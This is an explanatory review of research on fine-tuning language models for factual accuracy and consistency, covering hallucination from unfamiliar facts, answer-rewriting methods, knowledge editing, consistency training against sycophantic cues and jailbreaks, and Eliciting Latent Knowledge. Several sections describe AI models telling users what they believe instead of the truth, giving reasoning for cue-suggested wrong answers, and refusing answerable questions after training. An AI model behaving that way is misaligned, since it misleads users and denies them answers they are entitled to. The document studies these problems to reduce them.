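Fine-tuning on facts the model has seen only rarely can also do harm. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compares two training sets built from the same three kinds of question, about countries, sports and occupations. Every answer in both sets was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set covered popular subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other covered obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. All the test questions had other answers, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the training answers. Test accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

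Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap through attention, which controls how much each word in a language model's prompt influences the next word. They analysed a one-layer model that reads only a name and a question type, such as "occupation", and divides its attention between them, with weights that add up to 1. A well-known name points strongly to the right answer. If the name is obscure, the word "occupation" may be a better clue to an answer such as "actor" than the name is, so training shifts attention from the name to the question type. Every question about an occupation contains that word, so the shift affects all of them.

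In this simplified model, an answer becomes wrong when attention to the name falls to d/S or below, where S is how strongly the name points to the right answer and d is a constant. If d is 0.2, for example, the answer becomes wrong at 10% attention for a fact with an S of 2, and at 40% for a fact with an S of 0.5. Obscure facts should therefore be affected most, and they were in the real experiment. The two training sets gave similar accuracy on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as the test included more obscure ones. Llama 7B's attention to the names was also lower after training on obscure subjects.

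Training on more data didn't make up for including less familiar facts. On history questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, Llama 7B scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the data, 58.8% after training on all of it, and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half.

### How unfamiliar examples shape guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still lower the loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. They call this a "blind guess" and expect the model to make one whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

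Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two training sets of multiple-choice questions, producing two models. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's answers approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C. Both models still favored the right answer on familiar questions.

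The same approach can teach a model to decline. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, familiarity made no difference to how often the model declined.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, and declined when it scored 0.

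### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues applied this finding to the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. If a reward model's training data contains many true claims that are unfamiliar to it, it may learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores, and the model trained on those scores will then learn to invent details.

To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained what they call a conservative reward model. They built it from Llama 2 7B and trained it on Llama 2 7B's own answers, which they labelled with FActScore. Llama 2's claims about things it doesn't know are mostly false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The standard reward model learned from labelled GPT-3.5 answers instead.

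| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, share of true claims | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots, share of true claims | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The conservative version reduced the number of false claims without reducing the number of true ones, but being conservative may not be the only reason. It learned from Llama 2's answers and then scored answers from a version of Llama 2, while the standard version had learned from another model's writing.

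### Guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on new facts teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, and that it then also guesses on questions it could have answered correctly. Kang and colleagues provide good evidence for the first claim, because they changed only the answers to unfamiliar training questions and the model's guesses changed to match. Their results don't explain the second claim, since their models continued to do well on familiar questions.

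Kaplan and colleagues tested another explanation, that new facts disturb what the model has stored about similar things. They trained models on made-up facts about invented entities, some with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others with random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. Facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, but facts about random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowing, both kinds should have caused forgetting.

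This result favors interference, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess only when it sees a random identifier, and the test questions about real places contain none.

It is also unclear where in the model the damage occurs. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they trained only the attention layers, the model learned just 1% of the new facts and still answered 93% of the held-out ones correctly. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it learned 94% of the new facts, but held-out accuracy fell to 78%, the same as when they trained the whole model. These results seem to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' theory that changes to attention do the harm. But changes to the feed-forward layers alter the input to attention, so attention can shift too, and the theory predicts that all the held-out facts are hard to dislodge.

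Dang and colleagues found that attention to people's names weakened as errors increased. Adding a small number of known facts at the end of training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors. The added facts didn't include the test facts, so the model must still have stored many of the answers it had stopped giving.

### Rewriting training answers to fit the model

Instead of repairing the damage afterwards, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, changed the training answers so that they contained only what the model already knew. They started from 3,468 prompts and human-written answers in OASST1, an open collection of conversations. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

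1. GPT-5-mini splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge.
2. The untrained model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

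For Qwen3 4B, 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. Becker and colleagues compared this method with three others. FLAME replaces the human answers with the model's own answers from before fine-tuning. Evidence Rewrite does the same but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNIT-cut keeps the human answers but removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The tests used questions about 500 varied subjects (WildHallucinations) and requests for 500 biographies.

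| Training answers | Varied subjects: supported claims | Share supported | Refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 | 76.6% | 2 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | 81.2% | 0 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 1 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 55 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

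These figures imply that Recall Rewrite removed about 78% of the unsupported claims in biographies, but also half of the supported ones. UNIT-cut removed only about a third of the unsupported claims but kept nearly all the supported ones, so it may be the better choice where refusals are a serious drawback. Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore makes Recall Rewrite's gain look larger, with the score rising from 34.1% to 76.4%, because it counts a refusal as fully supported. Refusals alone contribute about 50 of the 76 points.

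The method also made the model refuse more of the questions it should have answered. In one test, half the questions were answerable and half were unanswerable because they contained an invented concept. The model's refusal rate on the unanswerable questions rose from 51% to 79%. By my calculation from the published precision and recall, its refusal rate on the answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Its average score on four benchmarks of general skills fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

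To test whether unknown claims were responsible, Becker and colleagues built three versions of the training set with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. When all the claims requiring knowledge were known to the model, 51.8% of its biography claims were supported and it refused 214 biographies. When half were unknown, 39.5% were supported and it refused 13, and when all were unknown, 39.1% were supported and it refused 4. On the varied subjects, the three models refused 97, 45 and 22 times. The same 302 examples therefore led to far more refusals when the other training answers contained no unknown claims. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, because the refusals were then the only examples of how to respond to unfamiliar material.

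### A new fact in one wording

Sometimes a model still needs to be corrected because it is wrong and the database is right. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) changed one answer at a time, then checked whether the correction carried over to paraphrases of the question and whether answers to unrelated questions changed. The table gives results for a BERT model that judges claims true or false.

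| Method | Edit succeeds | Paraphrases give the new answer | Other answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune first layer | 100% | 42.2% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tune all layers | 100% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning the first layer always changed the verdict on the original claim, but the model kept its old verdict on 58% of the paraphrases. An edit can therefore introduce an inconsistency. Fine-tuning all the layers mostly solved this problem but changed 13% of the unrelated answers. The problem was much milder in a model that writes out its answers, where fine-tuning the first layer carried the new answer over to about 90% of paraphrases. Fine-tuning all of that model's layers, however, changed nearly a third of the unrelated answers.

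KnowledgeEditor is a second network that learns to predict which weight changes will insert a fact. Its training penalizes the KL divergence between the model's answers to other questions before and after the edit. When De Cao and colleagues instead penalized the size of the weight changes, only 45% of the model's verdicts on other claims stayed the same.

Kaplan and colleagues found a similar difference when they taught a model thousands of new facts. They first trained it for one pass on known facts and froze a copy. Then they trained the model on known and new facts together, with a KL penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's answers. This reduced the drop on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA and penalties on weight changes helped far less.

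### Choosing database entries

These results favor testing the model on each entry before training. The entries it gets right only some of the time are the most useful, because the model has stored the fact but doesn't recall it reliably. Generating 170 answers per question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, takes a lot of compute for a large database, but Recall Rewrite used only ten answers per claim, and Ghosal and colleagues got useful results by sorting entries by the popularity of their subjects.

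Entries that the model never gets right are best left out or given the answer "I don't know". The second option can also reduce the number of right answers. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Unknown half of a training set this way, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of all questions. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, and wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%.

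If the training data must include some new entries, each should appear in several wordings, alongside known entries from the same relation, and training should use a KL penalty like Kaplan and colleagues'. Stopping training when accuracy on held-out known facts begins to fall also helps, although the model will then have learned few of the new entries. For facts that change often, retrieval avoids the problem because the model can read the entry instead of memorizing it.

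Selecting entries this way limits how much the model can come to agree with the database. For PaLM 2-S, it would exclude the 36% of facts labelled Unknown, where the model and the database disagree most. The selection also has to be repeated for every new model, since one model may have learned facts that another has not.

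## Whether gains reach new questions and domains

Most training experiments tested models on questions much like those they were trained on. BERT became more consistent on new relations, Flip-Flop Consistency improved results on new datasets, and Con-RAG kept more than half of its gain on a second dataset. But the question format stayed the same each time. Models trained for some other purpose provide a harder test, as do models trained to ignore one kind of distraction and tested on another.

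### Instruction tuning

Companies turn a pretrained language model into an assistant partly by instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of requests and good responses. The datasets used aren't meant to teach consistency, but they contain similar requests in many wordings. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) tested whether consistency improves as a side effect by comparing LLaMA 7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different dataset.

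| Measure | LLaMA 7B | Ten tuned versions | Versions that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 31.1% | 33.6% to 45.3% | 10 |
| MMLU, gap between best and worst of three instructions | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 1.1 points | 10 |
| ParaRel consistency | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% | 8 |
| Classification tasks, consistency when reworded | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% | 10 |
| Classification tasks, consistency when negated | 42.3% | 42.8% to 51.9% | 10 |

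The evidence is weakest for recall of facts. On ParaRel, only six of the tuned versions beat LLaMA by more than 1.4 points, the threshold that Fierro and colleagues set from LLaMA's variation between prompts. The largest gain was 2.9 points, half of what BERT gained from training on ParaRel sentences. Hagström and colleagues measured 67% consistency for LLaMA 7B, so these scores are comparable only within one study. The MMLU result is also less impressive than it looks, because LLaMA's accuracy on these four-option questions wasn't far above guessing and varied so little between instructions that there was little to improve. The base model and the tuned ones also received different prompts, which may explain some of the differences.

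To find out why consistency improved, Fierro and colleagues looked at LLaMA's internal state just after it processes the subject of a question. They converted this state into the 50 words it most strongly suggests and counted how many appear near that subject in Wikipedia. The share was higher in all ten tuned versions than in LLaMA. But two of those versions were no more consistent than LLaMA on ParaRel, so better recall about the subject isn't enough to improve consistency. Among the tuned versions, the more consistent ones tended to be those whose attention layers more often produced the final answer by the middle of the model.

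### Training on one task

Consistency can also fall during fine-tuning, even as the model improves. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 reasoning problems. In most of these problems, a model decides whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, learning that a bowling ball falls in the gutter makes a strike less likely.

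The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on between 1% and 100% of three training sets for this task, the largest of which had about 75,000 examples. With 5% of the data or less, the model gave every problem the same answer, so it was highly consistent and right about half the time. With more data, it began to distinguish between problems, so its accuracy rose and its consistency fell. Models trained on the full sets were right on 78% to 88% of the reworded problems and gave matching answers to 87% to 92% of pairs.

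The high consistency at the start was collapse, so losing it did no harm. Srikanth and colleagues suggest a measure that makes this easier to see. If a model's accuracy is A, and every problem has the same share of right answers across its wordings, then consistency is at its minimum,

1 − 2 · A · (1 − A).

One of the fully trained models had an accuracy of 84.6%, so its consistency had to be at least about 74%. It was actually 90.1%. By their formula, wording accounted for about 38% of the variation in whether this model was right, and differences between problems accounted for the rest. They think consistency might rise again with more training data, but they didn't test this.

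They also compared paraphrases written by people with ones written by language models. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases, which stayed closer to the original text. Most training experiments in this field use machine-written paraphrases for both training and testing, so their scores may overstate consistency on questions written by people. Part of the difference may come from looser paraphrasing, though, because the human writers could add small details, such as changing "The man got a discount" to "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

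### Answering as if a misleading cue were absent

A model may change its answer because the user mentions an opinion, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, treat this as a consistency problem, since the question is the same with or without the opinion. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

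1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. For half of the examples, it writes out its reasoning first.
2. The software adds a misleading cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. It picks the option at random, so the cue is sometimes right and the model can't succeed by always avoiding the suggested answer.
3. The model trains to give its original response to the question with the cue.

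If q is the question, c the cue and y the original response, the loss is −log P(y | q, c). This requires no reference answers. The two versions of the prompt aren't interchangeable, as two paraphrases would be, because the researchers know which one contains the distraction. The target answer also stays fixed during training and differs between questions, so collapsing to the same answer for every question wouldn't minimize this loss. But if the original response is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error when the cue is present.

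The researchers trained the model on 10,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary requests, then tested it on questions from other datasets, with eight kinds of cue that were not in the training data. For most cues, the table gives the percentage-point increase in how often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, it gives the share of answers that changed. The researchers trained the control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

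| Cue | Before | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model's reply already starts with a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
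| Outcomes of bets match the odds in the examples, then don't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the effect of most of the others. The average effect fell by 16 points, of which the control accounts for five. More varied training data helped. The full method, which used 64 wordings of the user's suggestion, reduced the effect of untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a version with only one wording.

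The result was weakest for the order in which two texts appear. Chua and colleagues point out that this case has no misleading text for the model to ignore. Every prompt must also put the texts in some order, so the method has no answer unaffected by order to use as a target.

Paraphrasing a question can also change a model's answer, and training GPT-3.5 to disregard a user's opinion did not reduce this variation. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each of 600 questions, and the researchers checked by hand that the right answer stayed the same. They measured how much the model's answers varied using entropy, which is one bit when ten answers split evenly between two options. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, for both the trained model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so the test left room for improvement.

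After training, accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, so it may have learned to ignore some things it should follow.

### Matching outputs or internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated this training on newer models from Google. They also tried a second method, which matches the model's internal states instead of its answers. For each layer and each token that the two prompts share after the cue, it computes the vector h that the model produces for the prompt with the cue, and the vector h₀ that a frozen copy produces for the prompt without it. The loss is the average of

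‖h − h₀‖²,

the squared distance between the two.

Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying the clean states into Gemma 2 2B while it processed prompts with a cue. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying a single layer raised the share only to 65%.

The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy without any suggestion.

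| Model | Avoided suggestion: before | Outputs matched | States matched | Accuracy: before | Outputs matched | States matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
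| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods raised the four Gemma models' resistance to suggested answers by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini already resisted most suggestions and gained little. Training it to match internal states lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points and raised its resistance by 0.7. The training data didn't include MMLU but used the same kind of cue, so these results are evidence of transfer to a new dataset, not to a new kind of cue. The researchers also used consistency training to make models less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised by extra text.

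Training a model on another model's answers can make it less accurate. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Using the model's own current answers avoids this problem, but Irpan and colleagues note that if those answers are bad, the method can make the model consistently bad.

When Gemma 3 4B was trained to match its outputs for two prompts, its internal states for those prompts moved further apart. Training it to match the states instead barely reduced the output loss. Two prompts can therefore lead to the same answer through different internal states, and testing only the answers wouldn't reveal this.

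### The medical image model on new X-rays

The X-ray model that Sadanandan and Behzadan trained in 2026 shows how easily a loss without a fixed target can lead to collapse. Their consistency loss averages the KL divergences in both directions. For a yes-or-no question, this works out to

½ · (p − p′) · (m − m′),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of "Yes" under two wordings, and m and m′ are the margins, meaning the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

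Suppose the margins for the two wordings are 1 and −1. The probabilities are then 73% and 27%, and the loss is about 0.46. If training adds 5 to the margin for every question about every image, the margins become 6 and 4, the probabilities become 99.8% and 98.2%, and the loss falls to about 0.02. The loss has fallen by 97%, but the model treats the two wordings no more alike than before, because their margins are still 2 apart. One easy way to reduce the loss like this is to answer "Yes" to everything, which the model learned to do within the first pass through the data.

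The combined loss adds a penalty based on the correct answer y:

L = ½ · [ KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P) ] + λ · [ −log P(y) − log P′(y) ],

with λ set to 1. In the example, the added part is about 1.6 before the shift. After it, the penalty is almost zero if the right answer is "Yes" but about 10 if it is "No". If half the images have each answer, the average rises to about 5, far more than the consistency part saves. The researchers found that a larger λ weakened the gain in consistency and a smaller one risked partial collapse.

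This solution requires labels only for the training data, 500 pairs of questions about MIMIC-CXR. PadChest is a Spanish collection with different patients and imaging methods. Flips fell less there than on MIMIC-CXR, but the average difference between margins fell nearly as much, by 68% on PadChest compared with 80%.

Accuracy on PadChest rose from 66.4% to 69.4%, a gain small enough to be chance with 250 questions. The score suggests that the model hadn't collapsed into always giving the same answer, which would have scored 50% because half of the right answers were "Yes" and half were "No". The flip rate after training, 7.8%, would be 19.5 questions out of 250, so it must be an average or cover a different number of questions. The X-rays were new but the questions were the same yes-or-no kind, so the result is weak evidence about open questions or other areas of medicine.

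### Telling the truth or predicting the source

All of these accuracy tests compare the model's answers with existing labels. People also want correct answers on subjects that no source covers, where this comparison is impossible. An argument from AI safety research gives reason to doubt that training on a source will produce correct answers on those subjects.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a model trained to predict what cameras will show. A plan might lead to pleasing footage because it involves tampering with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering even though the footage doesn't show it. They ask how to train a model to report such information. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked on the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

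The reasoning carries over to a model fine-tuned to agree with Wikipedia or a fact database:

1. The model could learn to give the answer that its own information best supports, or to give the answer that the source would give.
2. Wherever the source is right and the model has the relevant information, both policies produce the same answer and the same loss. Training gives no reason to prefer either.
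3. Wherever the source is wrong, predicting the source has a lower loss than telling the truth.
4. On a question that the source doesn't cover, the two policies may produce different answers, and there is no label to show which one the model learned.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, if the people who label the training data never make a mistake, the AI has no reason to prefer the truth over what the questioner believes, and its choice depends on causes that nobody understands. *How is the Alignment Research Center trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge?*, an explainer, argues that because people are sometimes mistaken, an AI earns approval more reliably by modelling their beliefs than by telling the truth.

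A few errors in the source can create a large difference in training loss between a model that copies the source and one that gives true answers. Suppose the source is wrong on 30 of 1,000 training questions. A model that always gives 99% probability to the source's answer has an average loss of 0.01, while a model that gives 99% to the true answer and 0.1% to each of the source's false answers has an average loss of about 0.22. Cleaning the training data makes the two losses equal, so the loss then favors neither model.

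The argument matters only if the model has information that the source lacks. A small model that learned everything about a subject from encyclopedia articles can add little to them. The concern is about systems that have information people don't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the research group EleutherAI, explains that we couldn't be sure of recovering that information. EleutherAI has its own project on the problem.

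Work from 2025 and 2026 partly addresses this problem, though it was mostly aimed at others. Recall Rewrite (Becker et al., 2026) removes claims from the training answers if the model doesn't already support them. This should eliminate many of the examples in which the source contradicts what the model has learned, so training should reward copying the source's errors less often. On the remaining examples, copying the source and answering from what the model has learned still earn the same reward.

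Consistency training against cues, as in Irpan and colleagues' 2025 experiments, penalizes a model for changing its answer when the user's stated belief changes. It therefore penalizes a model that predicts what the user believes. But it can't penalize a model for always predicting what the same encyclopedia says, because those predictions don't change with the user's stated belief.

A direct test would use questions on which the source is known to be wrong and the model has seen better evidence. Some of these could come from the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues confirmed within Wikipedia. A model trained to agree with the table of dukes could be asked when François de Bourbon-Montpensier received his duchy. If it gave the table's wrong date, that would suggest it had learned to predict the table. The correct answer, 1515, would suggest that it had used its other information. A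 useful test would need many more contradictions than they confirmed.

### Whether consistency can identify the truth

Another possible reply is to find the truth without relying on a source. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) argues that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. If a statement is true, for example, its negation is false. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the model's weights alone. It trains a small classifier, or probe, to read the model's internal states for a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and to assign each a probability p. The main part of the loss is

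[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]²,

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A second part penalizes uncertainty, since a probe could otherwise give both statements 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features satisfy this structure too. A probe can satisfy it using any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it concerns an animal. The probe gives the plain statement a probability of 1 if the property is present and 0 if it isn't, and does the reverse for the negation.

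| Plain statement | Truth probe: plain, negated | Animal probe: plain, negated |
|---|---|---|
| An albatross is a bird | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cardiff is the capital of Wales | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A rat is a cat | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Microsoft developed Yahoo! Messenger | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each pair adds up to 1 and contains no uncertainty, so both probes have a loss of zero. The animal probe is right about only two of the four statements. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which statement in each pair gets the 1, and all of them give a loss of zero.

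A prediction of what Wikipedia would say is also a feature of this kind, because a source that asserts a claim doesn't normally deny it too. The method therefore can't show whether a model is reporting the truth or predicting what a source would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of problem to persist in future unsupervised methods, for example as difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

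One objection is that the proof covers what the loss permits, not what training will find. A probe can only use features that the model represents in a readable form, and truth might be the easiest of them to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this and found settings in which unsupervised methods picked up a different feature. They conclude that these methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent. That may be truth in some cases, but we can't identify those cases from the loss.

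Adding rules eliminates some of the false candidates. The animal probe accepts both "a rat is a cat" and "a rat is a dog", so it would violate a rule that nothing is both a cat and a dog. A coherent but mistaken encyclopedia would still pass, however many rules we add, because a coherent encyclopedia breaks none of them.

Known facts can help determine which of two equally consistent answers is correct when consistency alone can't. Training on negation alone didn't make Calanzone and colleagues' model more accurate, but adding implications with known facts held fixed did. The labels in Sadanandan and Behzadan's combined loss serve the same purpose. On a subject without known facts, both approaches depend on the model applying what it learned elsewhere. The tests on new animals and new X-rays suggest that this can work when the new cases are similar to the training data.

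Chua and colleagues make a narrower case for consistency training. People may be able to check whether a model argues the same way in different contexts even when the subject is too difficult for them to judge whether the argument is correct. In the paper's experiment, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU gave coherent reasoning for a wrong answer that a cue had suggested. Training reduced this to 15.1%. It used no reference answers, because it only had to stop the cue from changing the answer. When the prompt included a user's suggestion, the trained model answered 59.0% of questions correctly, up from 48.0% before training. Without the suggestion, it answered 59.4% correctly.
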